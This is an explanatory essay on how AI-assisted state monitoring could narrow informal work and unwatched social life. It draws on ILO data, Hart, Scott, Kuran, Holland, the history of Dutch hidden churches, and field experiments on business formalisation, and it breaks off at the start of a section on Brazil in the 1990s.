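# AI monitoring and the shrinking of informal economic and social space

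## Informal work and how states see it

Informal work is lawful work that the state does not register, tax or protect in the way its laws provide. More than half of the world's workers do it. Until recently, most informal work left few written traces, as did much worship, political talk and private meeting. Phones, cameras and digital payments now leave records of all these activities, and software, including artificial intelligence (AI), can examine the records far faster than officials could.

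A woman who sells cut fruit from a cart might have no trading licence and might never have filed a tax return. If her customers pay by scanning a QR code on the cart, the money goes to her bank account. The company behind the payment app records the amount and minute of each sale, both accounts, and perhaps the location of a phone. From a few months of these records, an analyst could estimate her takings and working hours, identify her regular customers, and notice the fortnight when she was ill. Her bank holds her identity documents and can trace the money onward to a lender, school or relative.

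The tax office sees none of this by default. It learns the vendor's yearly takings only if it demands them or if the law requires the app or the bank to send them, which is known as third-party reporting. It can then compare the total with the turnover at which a trader must register. The city government has inspectors, complaints from shopkeepers and perhaps street cameras, and with location data it could place her on a particular corner at a particular hour. How much data these offices share depends on the country. Some countries have purpose limitation, a legal rule against using data for any purpose other than the one it was collected for. In others, the databases do not match. If her customers had paid in coins, only the vendor would have a full account of the business.

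### What counts as informal, and how many people it covers

Most governments now use the definition of the informal economy that the International Labour Organization (ILO), the United Nations agency for labour, adopted. Its *Recommendation concerning the transition from the informal to the formal economy* (2015) applies the term to all economic activity by workers and businesses that formal arrangements do not cover, or do not cover sufficiently, "in law or in practice". The definition therefore includes both a domestic worker whom labour law leaves out and a factory hand whose employer ignores a law that covers him. Statisticians count informal employment, which is a narrower concept. Our World in Data's *Share of workers in informal employment* (2026) describes informality as a characteristic of the job and not of the worker, so one person can hold a formal job by day and an informal one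 in the evening.

Neither term covers crime. The ILO's text excludes drug production, arms trafficking, trafficking in persons, money laundering and other trade in things that the law forbids. The fruit vendor is still included, though she may be breaking several rules, because the fruit is legal and only her way of selling it is not. This makes informal work an awkward target for enforcement. The ILO acknowledges that most people enter it because they have no other way to make a living, but in the same document it asks governments to penalise those who deliberately stay out of the formal economy to escape tax or labour law. It prefers formalisation, which brings businesses and workers into registration, taxation and legal protection.

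In 2025, 57.9 per cent of employed people worked informally, up from 57.4 per cent ten years earlier, according to ILO figures in the UN Statistics Division's *The Sustainable Development Goals Extended Report 2026* (2026). The number of informal workers has risen because the workforce has grown. Lennon (2026), in *Global employment stable but decent jobs in short supply*, reported that the ILO expected around 2.1 billion in 2026.

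| Region | Informal share of employment, 2025 (%) | Detail |
|---|---|---|
| Sub-Saharan Africa | 87.6 | 88.2 in 2015 |
| Central and Southern Asia | 83.9 | Southern Asia 85.6, Central Asia 40.4 |
| Eastern and South-Eastern Asia | 53.9 | 56.3 in 2015 |
| Latin America and the Caribbean | 51.2 | Virtually unchanged since 2015 |
| Western Asia and Northern Africa | 48.2 | Northern Africa 62.7, Western Asia 38.5 |
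| Oceania | 18.5 | Australia and New Zealand 1.4, the rest 77.2 |
| Northern America and Europe | 8.1 | Lowest of the regions |

These figures come from national surveys, not business registers, so they can include people who avoid the tax office. The surveys differ in design, and Our World in Data advises caution in comparing countries. The series it republishes counts growing food for one's own use as employment. Some of the 2.1 billion may therefore have few or no customers, and a government will learn little about them from payment records.

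Worldwide, employed men are more likely than employed women to work informally, but in poorer countries the reverse is true. *Women and the economy* (2025), an ILO brief, gives informal rates of 60 per cent for men and 55 per cent for women in 2024. In low-income countries, however, the women's rate is 4.9 percentage points higher than the men's, and in lower-middle-income countries it is 2.3 points higher. In richer countries the men's rate is higher by only about 2 points. Because the five-point world gap is larger than men's lead in any of these groups, employed women must be more concentrated than employed men in richer countries, where informal jobs are rarer. *Women Earn Half of Men's Labour Income Worldwide* (Moreno, 2025) reports a later ILO analysis that puts the world rates at 59 per cent for men and 56 per cent for women and finds the same reversal in poorer countries. In sub-Saharan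 Africa, according to the UN Statistics Division's *Decent work and employment*, 91.4 per cent of employed women and 86.0 per cent of employed men worked informally in 2024. A policy that restricts informal work therefore falls somewhat harder on women where such work is nearly universal.

UN DESA, the UN's economic and social affairs department, reports in its 2026 review of the development goals that 79 per cent of adults had an account with a bank, a mobile-money provider or another financial institution in 2025, up from 74 per cent in 2021. Most of the rise came from accounts that people use by card or phone. The informal share of employment hardly changed over the same period. Presumably many people have gained a financial record while keeping an informal job, like the vendor with her QR code.

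### How the idea got its name

Keith Hart, a British anthropologist, went to Ghana in 1965 to study how rural migrants became citizens through political parties, associations and schools. He rented rooms in Nima, a slum on the edge of the capital, Accra. In *Reflections on Ghana's Informal Economy at Fifty Years*, Hart recalled that the plan failed at once because Ghana was then a police state and nobody would talk politics with him. The street trade was impossible to miss, so he studied that instead and collected about seventy case studies of individual enterprise.

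Hart recalls in *African Enterprise and the Informal Economy* that the police seldom came to Nima except on occasional raids in force, but that the Special Branch, the political police, kept him under surveillance and often harassed people he spoke to. This is one man's memoir and proves little by itself, but it does show trade flourishing and political talk dwindling in the same streets, under a state that watched politics much more closely than trade.

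At a 1971 conference on urban unemployment in Africa, Hart challenged economists who saw cities filling with jobless people. He argued that the people he knew were working, for irregular and often low returns, in ways the economists could not count. In *Informal Income Opportunities and Urban Employment in Ghana* (1973), he asked whether the urban poor were a passive, exploited majority or whether their informal activities had some power of their own to raise incomes. According to *Late 1960s Study in Accra, Ghana*, a summary by WIEGO, a research and advocacy network for informal workers, his answer was both. The summary also shows that the term has narrowed since. Hart's list of informal activities included both legitimate work, such as tailoring, hawking and barbering, and illegitimate work, such as smuggling, drug-pushing and receiving stolen goods, while the ILO's definition includes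 only the legitimate kind.

In a comment under *The informal economy*, a post on his website The Memory Bank, Hart wrote that he never meant to coin a concept and that an ILO report on Kenya turned his ideas into one. He came to regret part of the result, writing that the label describes people by something they lack and that by adopting it he had exchanged the life of the slum for an abstract category "that helped bureaucrats to understand and ultimately control others".

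### Legibility

The American political scientist James C. Scott, who had earlier studied how peasants quietly resist authority, generalized that worry in *Seeing Like a State* (1998). He uses the word "legibility" for the extent to which a state can identify, count and compare people and what they do. Rinehart (2024), in *James C. Scott, Legibility, and the Omnipresence of Tech*, quotes the central passage, in which Scott calls the premodern state "partially blind" to its subjects' wealth, landholdings, location and identity. Such a state has trouble taxing people, conscripting them or preventing a revolt.

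Surnames are one of Scott's examples. In a village where everyone knows everyone, a first name and a nickname are enough. But a tax clerk in the capital with four hundred men called Juan on his list needs a local guide to tell them apart, and the guide may have reasons not to help. In 1849 the Spanish governor of the Philippines, Narciso Clavería, ordered families to adopt permanent surnames from a printed catalogue. With a fixed surname that passes from father to child, a clerk can connect this year's tax roll with last year's, and both with a court file or a list of conscripts, without asking anyone in the village.

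Scott held that seeing this way depends on leaving most things out. The clerk's list has a column for what Juan owes but none for the failed harvest. Törnberg, Söderström and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial intelligence and the state*, argue that AI changes the method "from variables to patterns" and "from surveys to sensors". Census officials decide in advance what to ask, whereas a model that analyzes payments or images can sort people by patterns no official specified. Törnberg and colleagues offer this as groundwork for research, not as a finding about any particular government.

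Rinehart doubts that more data has solved the state's old problem. He points to a 2019 Pew survey in which 27 per cent of Facebook users felt the company's advertising categories misrepresented them, and another 11 per cent had no category. His caution is fair, but the evidence is old and concerns guesses about people's tastes, whereas a tax office needs only a fruit vendor's name and turnover.

### Five steps from activity to penalty

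A record harms nobody by itself. There are five steps between a sale from an unlicensed cart and a fine for it, and the same five apply to a street protest or a prayer meeting.

1. Record: somebody or some device makes a record of the activity, such as a payment entry, a photograph or an inspector's note.
2. Identify: somebody ties the record to a particular person.
3. Compare: an official or a program sets the facts against a rule, such as a turnover threshold or a ban on trading near a station.
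4. Decide: the authority chooses whether to pursue the case.
5. Act: it sends a bill, freezes an account, takes away the cart or makes an arrest.

A breach leads to a penalty only if all five steps succeed, so the chance of a penalty is the product of the chances of success at each step. If each step works nine times in ten, about 59 breaches in a hundred lead to a penalty (0.9 to the fifth power is 0.59). If the first four steps never fail but the city has only enough inspectors to deal with one cart in fifty, two in a hundred do. A gap at a single step is enough to leave informal space, meaning economic, political or religious activity that continues because authorities do not record it or do not act on it. A cheaper camera or a better algorithm may therefore change very little while another step remains the bottleneck.

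AI reduces the work in some of these steps more than in others. Payment systems and phones do much of the recording without AI, but AI can now turn video, speech and free text into entries that officials can search. Identification takes much less work than it used to because of face recognition and programs that match differently spelled names across databases. Ordinary software can compare a million turnovers with a numerical threshold overnight. Applying a rule written in words, for instance to judge whether a message is an invitation to an unregistered religious service, used to require a human reader, but language models can now do it in bulk.

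At the decision step, models can rank cases and draft notices, though the law may still require an official to sign. Some actions, such as sending a fine by text message or freezing an account, cost almost nothing per case, while others, such as confiscating a cart or hearing an appeal, still take people and time. Low-cost checking also leads to more mistakes because more people are checked. A system that wrongly flags 1 per cent of ten million honest traders produces 100,000 false positives, and the trader is usually the first person who has to work to correct the error.

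Some gaps in enforcement are deliberate. An official who sees a breach and chooses not to enforce the rule is practising forbearance, and better technology does not remove that choice. Other gaps exist only because monitoring was expensive, and AI can close these. If nearly all of them closed and officials also stopped practising forbearance, the result would be full enforcement, in which the state detects and penalises nearly every breach of a rule.

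As the gaps narrow, people who earn their living outside the state's records may lose it, keep it, or gain something from being on record. Social life may also be affected, above all for dissenters and religious minorities who have relied on not being watched. The ILO's test of lawful goods and services does not carry over to social life, since some governments forbid the worship or the protest itself. The five steps also understate the effect on social life. People may give up lawful speech, worship or association at the recording step because they fear being watched, even with no penalty in sight, which lawyers call a chilling effect.

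Informal economic or social activity that disappears from view has not necessarily ended. If payments to a fruit vendor's QR code stop, she may have given up selling, registered and opened a business account, or moved her cart to a district with laxer inspectors. She may also have gone back to cash, as vendors in the Indian state of Karnataka did in 2025 after tax notices based on their digital takings. An analyst with only the old payment account cannot tell these four cases apart, even though she has lost her living if she stopped selling and may have gained a pension if she registered. Distinguishing them requires other evidence, such as a household survey, a business register or interviews at the place where she sold fruit.

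## Hidden churches and tolerated street stalls before digital records

Before digital records, people who broke the rules by trading, worshipping or criticising their rulers relied on either concealment or official forbearance. The two can look the same from the street, but concealment fails once officials discover the activity, whereas forbearance can end whenever officials, or the people they answer to, decide to act.

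### Worship behind ordinary house fronts

The Sephardic Jews who settled in Amsterdam around 1600 came from families that had hidden their religion. Rulers in Spain and Portugal had forced many Jews to become Christians, but some converts kept Jewish customs at home (da Silva Perez and Thule Kristensen, *Gender, Space, and Religious Privacy in Amsterdam*, 2021). They could no longer go to a synagogue, so the religion survived largely through what women did indoors, such as lighting candles on Friday evening, baking matzah and teaching the prayers and fasts. The Inquisition, the church court that prosecuted such converts, knew this and investigated households. Its file on Leonor Gutierrez records that every Saturday morning she turned the image of the Virgin Mary at the head of her bed to the wall, which the court presumably learned from someone who had been in the room.

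Amsterdam banned public worship outside the Reformed Church, the Calvinist church it endorsed, but did not hunt for secret Jews. In 1612 the leaders of one Jewish congregation signed a contract with a carpenter for a synagogue. They called the building a *casa*, or house, and ordered a conventional front with a Dutch gable, red brick and green doors. The carpenter almost certainly knew it was a synagogue, because they also forbade any work from before sunset on Friday until Sunday night.

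In February 1578 an agreement made Catholicism the only religion that Amsterdam allowed in public. Three months later Calvinist nobles took the city, and a new council gave the church buildings to the Reformed Church. Catholics soon began to worship in private houses. Nobody had to join the Reformed Church, and by the start of the seventeenth century an unwritten compromise let other faiths worship in private if they did not challenge the Reformed Church's place as the only visible one.

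The historian Benjamin Kaplan studied clandestine churches across Europe in "Fictions of Privacy" (2002), which The Wilson Quarterly summarises in *The Birth of Religious Toleration*. The Dutch called such a church a *schuilkerk*. Most were inside homes and some were in warehouses or barns, but none looked like a place of worship from the street. In 1700 Amsterdam had thirty: twenty Catholic, six Mennonite (a Protestant minority) and four belonging to other groups. Neighbours would have noticed so many congregations gathering regularly in a crowded city, and Kaplan does not think the churches fooled anyone. He calls their privacy a fiction that allowed Europeans "to tolerate knowingly what they could not bring themselves to accept fully".

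Embassies used the same fiction. A Catholic ambassador in Protestant London could keep a chapel in his residence. English Catholics attended it, which led to clashes, some violent, from the 1560s to the 1650s. The legal doctrine of extraterritoriality grew out of this practice. It treats an embassy as if it stood on the ambassador's home soil, so a local Catholic who attended Mass there had broken no local law.

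Magistrates had practical reasons to tolerate hidden churches. Kooi (2009), in *Tolerant Holland*, points out that political power in the Dutch Republic was very local and that members of the privileged Reformed Church were a minority of the population. A town council that closed every chapel would have made enemies of many townspeople. Spaans (2002) warns in *Religious Policies in the Seventeenth-Century Dutch Republic* that it is harder to establish how toleration worked from day to day, because the surviving debates concern principles more than practice.

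Besides hiding their churches, Catholics in Utrecht paid officers bribes and "recognition fees", according to *Catholic Survival in the Dutch Republic* (2024), a study of the city by the historian Genji Yasuhira. A recognition fee was in effect a standing payment for inaction. Payment did not guarantee safety. Yasuhira quotes a letter of April 1640 in which Johannes Wachtelaer told a colleague about the "hostile assaults" and "persecution" that Utrecht's Catholics had suffered since the previous year. The Reformed Church put constant pressure on the city's magistrates, and when they gave in to it, they already knew where Catholics met.

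In 1796, after a revolution backed by French troops, the new Batavian Republic separated church and state and gave Catholics equal rights, so they no longer needed to disguise their churches or rely on an officer's goodwill.

### Dissent offstage

Political dissenters have usually had less to offer officials than prosperous congregations had, and have depended more on concealment. James C. Scott, whose idea of legibility describes what a state can see, also studied how people speak out of its hearing, in *Domination and the Arts of Resistance* (1990). His "public transcript" is how subordinates and powerful people speak and behave in front of each other. The "hidden transcript" is what subordinates say offstage, "beyond direct observation by powerholders", as quoted in Understanding Society's *Analyzing peasant consciousness* (2009). The places where they can speak freely, such as back streets,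 slave quarters and rice paddies, are therefore as important as what they say. Scott wrote that "the more menacing the power, the thicker the mask", a line Cochrane quotes in *Thought Provokers*. A landlord who hears only deference from his tenants learns little about what they think of him, especially when they fear him most.

Scott later conceded that his division of people into dominant and dominated was too simple. In The Conversation's interview *When the revolution becomes the state it becomes my enemy again*, he said that every layer of a group has hidden transcripts and gave ordinary politeness as an example. Scholars have also questioned his account of how private grumbling turns into open revolt, according to civilresistance.info's reading list.

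The economist Timur Kuran offered a mechanism for that step. His term "preference falsification" means professing in public a preference that differs from the one a person holds in private. In the model that Kuran (1989) set out in *Sparks and prairie fires*, a person's private preference *x* lies between 0, full support for the government, and 1, full support for the opposition. The person then chooses a public position *y* to make the following sum as large as possible:

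R(*y*) + N(*y* | *x*)

R is the reward or punishment that comes from being known to hold position *y*, and it improves as more people take the same side. N is the satisfaction of being honest, which is greatest when *y* equals *x*. The sum leaves out the benefit of a new government because one person's stand hardly affects whether the government falls. While the opposition looks small, R outweighs N for nearly everyone, and even people who detest the government applaud it. As the opposition appears to grow, supporting it becomes safer, and people with milder objections find it worth being honest. Each person therefore has a threshold, the amount of visible opposition at which they will join.

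Kuran applied the idea to the fall of communism in *Now out of Never* (1991). *COU 4*, a University of Rochester teaching exercise, reduces it to ten people deciding whether to join a protest. In the illustration below, a person's threshold is the number of others who must already be protesting before that person joins. Person 1, with a threshold of 0, will protest alone. Person 10, with a threshold of 10, will not join because there are only nine others.

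| Situation | Thresholds of Persons 1 to 10 | Final number protesting |
|---|---|---|
| No conversation | 0, 2, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6, 7, 8, 10 | 1 |
| A friend emboldens Person 2 | 0, **1**, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6, 7, 8, 10 | 9 |
| A friend emboldens Person 6 instead | 0, 2, 2, 3, 4, **4**, 6, 7, 8, 10 | 1 |
| A friend emboldens Person 2, but Person 3 is warier | 0, **1**, **3**, 3, 4, 5, 6, 7, 8, 10 | 2 |

At first Person 1 stands in the square alone, because Persons 2 and 3 are each waiting for two others. Then a friend tells Person 2 over dinner that he too is sick of the government, and her threshold falls from 2 to 1. She joins Person 1. Person 3 now sees two protesters and joins, Person 4 sees three and joins, and so on until nine people are out. If the friend has dinner with Person 6 instead, nobody else joins, because Person 6 needs to see four protesters and there is only one. In the last row, Person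 2 still joins after the conversation, but Person 3 needs to see three protesters and there are only two, so the protest stalls.

Nobody watching the square could have told these groups apart beforehand. Kuran's main historical example is Iran, where the CIA judged the Shah's position very secure in September 1977, sixteen months before he fled. Even Ayatollah Khomeini, who led the revolution from exile, told close associates in the spring of 1978 that the Shah would survive. Preference falsification had misled the regime's opponents as much as its friends. Some governments tried to find out what people thought but kept the results secret. According to a note in *Now out of Never*, every issue of communist Czechoslovakia's official bulletin on public opinion carried a reminder to researchers that it was "not even for your friends and acquaintances".

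The model is an imperfect guide to real protests. Nobody can observe thresholds directly, and Macy and Evtushenko (2020) show that tiny differences in them can stop a cascade, which makes the outcome very hard to predict. Slee (2012), in *What Cascade Theories Don't Tell Us*, argues that commentators left out important things when they stretched such theories to explain social media's role in the 2011 Arab uprisings.

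Private talk can also discourage people from protesting. In Barbera and Jackson's *A Model of Protests, Revolution, and Information* (2016), people who want change each learn the views of one other person. Those who meet a supporter of the government lose confidence and stay at home. The rest can foresee this and may stay at home too, so a little communication can prevent a revolt that would have happened if people had known nothing about each other's views, or everything. Barbera and Jackson also explain that because joining an open demonstration is risky, the size of the crowd shows how many people will take a risk, while private messages can show only how many sympathise. East Germans marched in Leipzig on thirteen consecutive Mondays in the autumn of 1989. Lohmann recounts that turnout peaked at more than 300,000 on 6 November, a few days before the Berlin Wall fell.

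Police can prevent what the second row of the table describes without knowing anybody's threshold, as long as Person 2 and her friend suspect somebody is listening and talk about football instead.

### Stalls and squatters in Latin America

Street vendors cannot hide, because customers need to find them, so concealment does not explain how they trade without a licence. Many observers attribute it to weak government, with too few inspectors or corrupt ones, but the political scientist Alisha Holland disagreed. In *Forbearance*, she defined her subject as the "intentional and revocable nonenforcement of law" and looked for ways to distinguish politicians who cannot enforce a rule from those who prefer not to.

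Holland spent thirteen months between 2011 and 2013 in Lima, Bogotá and Santiago, and interviewed roughly 75 local politicians and 200 officials. In Santiago she visited the office in charge of street trading in each of 34 districts. She asked how many unlicensed vendors the district had counted, and how often it had called in the national police for an operation against them in each of the past three months. The vendor totals came close to the 47,595 counted in a separate 2010 census. She then compared the operations with arrests for ordinary crime in the same districts.

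Poor districts carried out fewer operations against vendors, after allowing for their number of vendors. They did not make fewer arrests for ordinary crime, so a lack of police capacity is unlikely to explain the difference. Holland warns that 34 districts are too few for precise estimates. Officials in poor districts thought a mayor would lose support by clearing the streets, while officials in better-off districts thought a mayor would gain it. Their answers are more persuasive than the regression because they point to a motive, and that motive reverses where the voters are richer.

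For squatting, or building a home on land without the right to it, she followed cases in Bogotá and Lima from the first occupation through detection, a legal case and a demolition order to eviction. No single institution in Lima was responsible for monitoring land invasions, and city officials told her that they did not track new ones. Court cases took between five and ten years. She estimated that the open cases covered about 4,500 illegal occupations, but officials could report only 212 evictions through legal means. Evictions that needed a local mayor's help almost never went ahead. Ignorance and forbearance can overlap, as in Lima, because a government can avoid awkward decisions by giving nobody the task of looking.

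Mayors could give people something valuable by tolerating street vending and squatting. Holland's article for Good Authority, *Why all the illegal street vending*, reports that vendors in Lima valued being able to sell on central streets at about $1,560 a year, while the city's largest formal welfare programme paid poor families only around $115. In Bogotá, where most squatters came from the poorest third of the population, families paid an average of $2,000 for an unserviced plot, and such plots sold for $9,900 once the city had extended services.

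In a related paper, Holland (2015) used a survey experiment in Bogotá and a database of campaign platforms in Lima, and concluded that forbearance had a clearer effect on how people voted than redistribution through taxes did. She told Princeton University in *Forbearance as Redistribution* (2017) that decentralisation since the 1990s helps to explain why, because voters now elect the mayors who decide how to enforce the law. She also tried to extend the theory to other countries with survey data from across Latin America, but a reviewer in *Urban Studies* found that part less convincing than the case studies. Three capital cities are also a narrow base for claims about cities such as Lagos or Dhaka.

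### What toleration cost

Vendors and squatters who depend on forbearance have no legal claim they can defend in court. A new mayor can send in the police, much as Utrecht's magistrates could act against Catholics in 1639 after years of leaving them alone. An officer who can choose whether to punish can also take bribes not to. Recognition fees show how regular such payments can become, and an unlicensed vendor cannot easily complain about an inspector or local gang that demands money. The extent of bribery varies, however. In Santiago, officials said that police corruption played little part in enforcement against vendors, and although they had an interest in saying so, the vendors Holland interviewed agreed.

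Inaction can also protect people who harm others. An employer who withholds wages or blocks a fire exit benefits from absent inspectors just as a fruit vendor does. Violence inside a household or a closed congregation is harder to stop if the authorities habitually don't ask what happens there. Squatters may build on slopes prone to landslides, and their poorer neighbours may have to live beside a settlement without sewers. Holland told Princeton Alumni Weekly that officials also often fail to enforce laws that the rich break, such as tax laws.

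Holland's most serious reservation, which she states in the summary of her book, is that forbearance supports people whom their governments have failed but also perpetuates the "exclusionary welfare policies from which it grows". A mayor who can win a poor district by leaving its stalls alone has less need to offer its residents pensions or housing. But the vendors still benefited from their stalls in the meantime, and removing the stalls would not have given them pensions.

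Better detection can make activities harder to hide and also make officials less willing to tolerate them, because some toleration depends on officials being able to pretend they do not know. If Amsterdam's council had received a written list of every Catholic service each week, Reformed preachers could have demanded to know why it did nothing. Such records can increase political pressure on officials to act, but officials may still choose not to.

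Bogotá already had records of its squatters. A city agency used satellite images and inspectors' visits to find new houses on occupied land. The water company logged 23,024 new provisional connections between 2006 and 2011, which Holland used as a rough and probably high count of illegal homes. After a 2008 court ruling, the company could not refuse a household water because it occupied the land illegally, so the authorities were supplying water to houses they had mapped as illegal. Finer satellite images would have made little difference to those families, who had more to fear from a change of mayor. The Inquisition gave Leonor Gutierrez no such protection once it learned which way her picture faced.

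## What stricter enforcement does to informal workers: research from 1971 to 2025

Holland's research explains why mayors leave street stalls and squatters alone. Whether stricter enforcement would make vendors and other informal workers better or worse off is a separate question. Hart argued in 1971 that the urban poor were working for irregular and often low returns, but that did not settle it. Economists have since studied the question with field experiments, records of labour inspections and mathematical models. The effect depends largely on why a business is informal.

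### Three accounts of why firms stay informal

The Peruvian economist Hernando de Soto argued in the 1980s that many informal businesses are potentially productive and that the cost of registering keeps them out of the formal economy. He proposed making registration cheaper and simpler, which many governments have tried. A harsher account describes informal firms as parasites that could survive while paying taxes and obeying regulations but make more money by evading both. On this view, they also tie up workers and customers that more productive firms could use, so the state should enforce its rules.

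The economists Rafael La Porta and Andrei Shleifer compared these explanations in 2014 and favoured a third. They argued that most informal businesses are a means of survival for people with little schooling and are too unproductive to bear the costs of being formal. If so, cheaper registration will change little, and stricter enforcement will close businesses without bringing them into the formal economy.

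*Informality*, a review of this research by Ulyssea, Bobba and colleagues (2025), treats the three accounts as descriptions of different firms that exist side by side. In *Firms, Informality, and Development*, Ulyssea (2018) estimated how many informal firms in Brazil fit each description. Ulyssea used a model economy rather than a survey of owners, since few people know what they would do under rules that do not exist. In the model, firms of differing productivity decide whether to register and, if they do, whether to employ some workers off the books. After fitting the model to Brazilian data, Ulyssea removed the extra cost of entering the formal sector to see which simulated informal firms would register and which of the others could survive in the formal sector.

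Ulyssea estimated that De Soto's account fitted 9.3 per cent of the informal firms, the parasite account 41.9 per cent and the survival account 48.8 per cent. These figures come from a model of one middle-income country and do not show how many people depend on each kind of firm. But they suggest why stricter enforcement is risky. An inspector who finds an unregistered workshop cannot easily tell whether its owner is pocketing unpaid tax or barely getting by, and both kinds of firm are common in the estimates.

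### Two vendors and a fine

An invented example shows how the same enforcement can lead one vendor to register and another to close. A shirt seller earns 300 a month and a peanut seller earns 120. Registering would cost either of them 60 a month in taxes and paperwork, but bring benefits worth 10, such as easier borrowing. The fine for trading unregistered is 500. Either woman could close her stall and take a job that pays 80.

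If *p* is the chance that the city detects an unregistered vendor in a given month, each woman compares three amounts:

- staying informal: earnings − 500*p*
- registering: earnings − 60 + 10
- closing: 80

| Choice | Shirt seller | Peanut seller |
|---|---|---|
| Stay informal, 2% chance of detection | **290** | **110** |
| Stay informal, 90% chance of detection | −150 | −330 |
| Register | 250 | 70 |
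| Close and take the other job | 80 | 80 |

At a 2 per cent chance of detection, the expected fine is 10 a month and both women do best by staying informal. At 90 per cent, the expected fine is 450. The shirt seller registers and keeps 250. The peanut seller would keep only 70 if she registered, so she closes and takes the job that pays 80. The shirt seller is 40 a month worse off, and the peanut seller has lost 30, more than a quarter of what she had.

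Detection can have this effect at rates far below 90 per cent. The peanut seller closes once detection passes 8 per cent, whereas the shirt seller registers once it passes 10 per cent. At 9 per cent, the city has driven out the poorer vendor while the better-off one carries on unregistered. Above 10 per cent, further increases in detection change neither woman's decision.

The penalty matters as much as the chance of detection, because the expected fine is the product of the two. A fine of 500 is more than four months of the peanut seller's earnings, and a city cannot collect money she does not have. If the most it can do is take her cart, which costs 40 to replace, her expected loss at 90 per cent detection is 36. She would keep 84 a month by staying informal, slightly more than the other job pays.

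The effect of strict enforcement also depends on the price of registering. If the price fell from 60 to 40, the peanut seller would keep 90 as a registered vendor, and strict enforcement would lead her to join the formal economy and continue running her stall. The same discount would have no effect at 2 per cent detection, where neither woman would register unless the price fell below 20.

The example is simplified. The job at 80 may not exist, or may itself be informal, and if a thousand peanut sellers apply for such jobs at once, the pay will probably fall. Vendors who remain may pick up the customers of those who close. A real vendor can bribe an inspector, hide half her takings or move, and she may fear a large fine more than its average cost implies. The example also omits false positives, which would make even a registered vendor pay, and any public benefit from the shirt seller's taxes.

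### Paying, helping and inspecting informal firms

Researchers have tested de Soto's remedy repeatedly, with disappointing results. In *The Demand for, and Consequences of, Formalization among Informal Firms in Sri Lanka* (2013), de Mel, McKenzie and Woodruff told informal firms how to register and offered to refund the direct costs, but registration did not increase. They then offered other firms cash to register. About a fifth did so when offered between half a month's and one month's profit for the median firm, and about half did when offered two months' profit.

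The cash results suggest that owners expected registration to cost them more than the fee. Those who still refused most often cited problems with land ownership, which neither a refund nor a modest payment could fix. When De Mel and colleagues surveyed the firms again 15 to 31 months later, those that had formalised had higher average profits, largely because a few had grown rapidly. The firms' behaviour had otherwise changed little, though their owners expressed more trust in the state.

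According to Ulyssea and colleagues, Rocha and co-authors (2018) studied how a national programme in Brazil affected entrepreneurs with at most one employee. Its first phase abolished the cost of registering, and formalisation did not rise. Its second phase also cut their taxes substantially, and formalisation rose by about 11 per cent. The increase came from existing informal firms that registered, and the programme did not lead more people to start businesses. Like the two vendors, these entrepreneurs seem to have cared more about continuing taxes than the one-off cost of registering, although a tax cut big enough to persuade them also reduces government revenue from firms that were already paying.

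Benin's government tried to make formality more useful to small firms and created a simple legal status for them. In *Does Inducing Informal Firms to Formalize Make Sense?*, Benhassine, McKenzie and colleagues (2018) randomly assigned 3,600 informal businesses in Cotonou, the country's largest city, to one of three packages of help or a control group. Few firms registered when they received only information. The full package, which added access to training, support in opening a bank account and help in dealing with the tax office, raised registration by 16.3 percentage points. Yet the newly registered firms had no higher sales or profits, and the researchers calculated that formalising them cost more than the extra tax they would pay over the next decade. The return would have been better if the programme had targeted firms that already resembled formal ones, which were the firms least in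 need of help.

The effect of the information visits in Benin also seems to have depended on who made them. Ulyssea and colleagues report that when the researchers later repeated the visits without the original experiment's well-qualified staff, they found no effect.

In *A Helping Hand or the Long Arm of the Law?*, de Andrade, Bruhn and McKenzie (2016) compared help with enforcement in Belo Horizonte, Brazil. They randomly assigned informal firms to a control group or one of four treatments. One group received information about registering, and another received the same information along with free registration and the use of an accountant. A third group was due for a visit from a municipal inspector. For the fourth, the inspector was to visit a neighbouring firm, to see whether news of the visit would spread.

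Information and free registration had no effect on registration or a negative one. Assigning an inspector to a firm raised registration by a small but statistically significant amount. For firms that received a visit because of the experiment, the estimated effect was 21 to 27 percentage points. This estimate is larger because not every firm assigned an inspector was visited. For example, if assignment leads to a visit one time in five and raises registration by 5 points across all assigned firms, each visit must raise the chance of registration by about 25 points. Visits to neighbours had no detectable effect.

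De Andrade and colleagues concluded that most informal firms will not register unless forced to, which suggests that being formal does little for the owner. The government gained, however, because the tax from firms of this size more than covered the cost of the inspections. The result was nearly the opposite in Benin, where the state paid for persuasion and got little back.

Ulyssea and colleagues conclude from the research as a whole that enforcement has the largest effects on formalisation. The larger Sri Lankan payment led more firms to register than an inspection in Belo Horizonte did, but few governments could afford to give every informal business two months' profit. A more serious limit on the experiments is their small scale. An owner who closed after an inspection could look for other work in a city where almost nothing else had changed, and one who registered still had unregistered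 competitors nearby, but neither would be true if the city detected every informal business.

### Employees of inspected firms

Many informal workers are employees, and some of them work off the books for registered companies. Mexico's labour ministry inspects registered companies at random, so those it visited can be compared fairly with those it did not. *Increasing the Cost of Informal Workers* (2020) used more than 600,000 of these inspections from 2005 to 2016. An informal worker had a 14 per cent chance of becoming formal at the same work site in an average quarter, and a 21 per cent chance in the quarter of an inspection.

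Inspections also left some workers worse off. Samaniego de la Parra and Bujanda (2024) analysed nearly half a million inspections, in a study that Ulyssea and colleagues summarise. They found that one year after a firm's first inspection, its formal workforce was 11 per cent smaller than that of comparable firms. The gap then settled at about 15 per cent and was still there 18 months after the inspection. Informal workers at inspected firms became unemployed more often, and formal workers more often left for other employers. Inspections therefore gave some workers the legal protection they were due but caused others at the same firms to lose their jobs.

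Workers who became formal benefited substantially. Finamor (2024) estimated that an average informal employee would give up 18.7 per cent of earnings to have the job made formal. Greater stability and better prospects in the job market accounted for 62 per cent of that value, and social insurance for the rest. Samaniego de la Parra and Sharma (2025) put the value at 14 to 20 per cent of the median monthly wage in Mexico. Employees therefore seem to value formality much more than the business owners of Cotonou or Belo Horizonte did, which is unsurprising because employees get the pension while owners pay the taxes.

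Employers may recover some of the cost. *Enforcement of Labor Regulation and Informality* shows that where inspections are frequent, workers pay for legally required benefits through lower wages. The lowest formal wages cannot fall in the same way, so the jobs that pay them become more attractive, and some informal workers want to move into them. Whether they can depends on how many of those jobs employers still offer, and the Mexican results are not encouraging.

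In an earlier review, *Informality*, Ulyssea (2020) recommended stricter enforcement against unregistered businesses but not against registered ones that employ people off the books. Ulyssea expected that enforcing registration would bring substantial gains in productivity and output without necessarily increasing unemployment. The advice makes sense if the aim is to grow the formal economy, but it puts pressure on businesses like the peanut seller's and lets registered companies with informal staff keep their advantage.

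### Informal work after a job loss

People who lose a formal job often cannot afford to be unemployed, especially in countries with little unemployment insurance. Informal work gives them a fallback. The best evidence of how much this fallback matters comes from Brazil in the 1990s, when the government opened the economy to imports.

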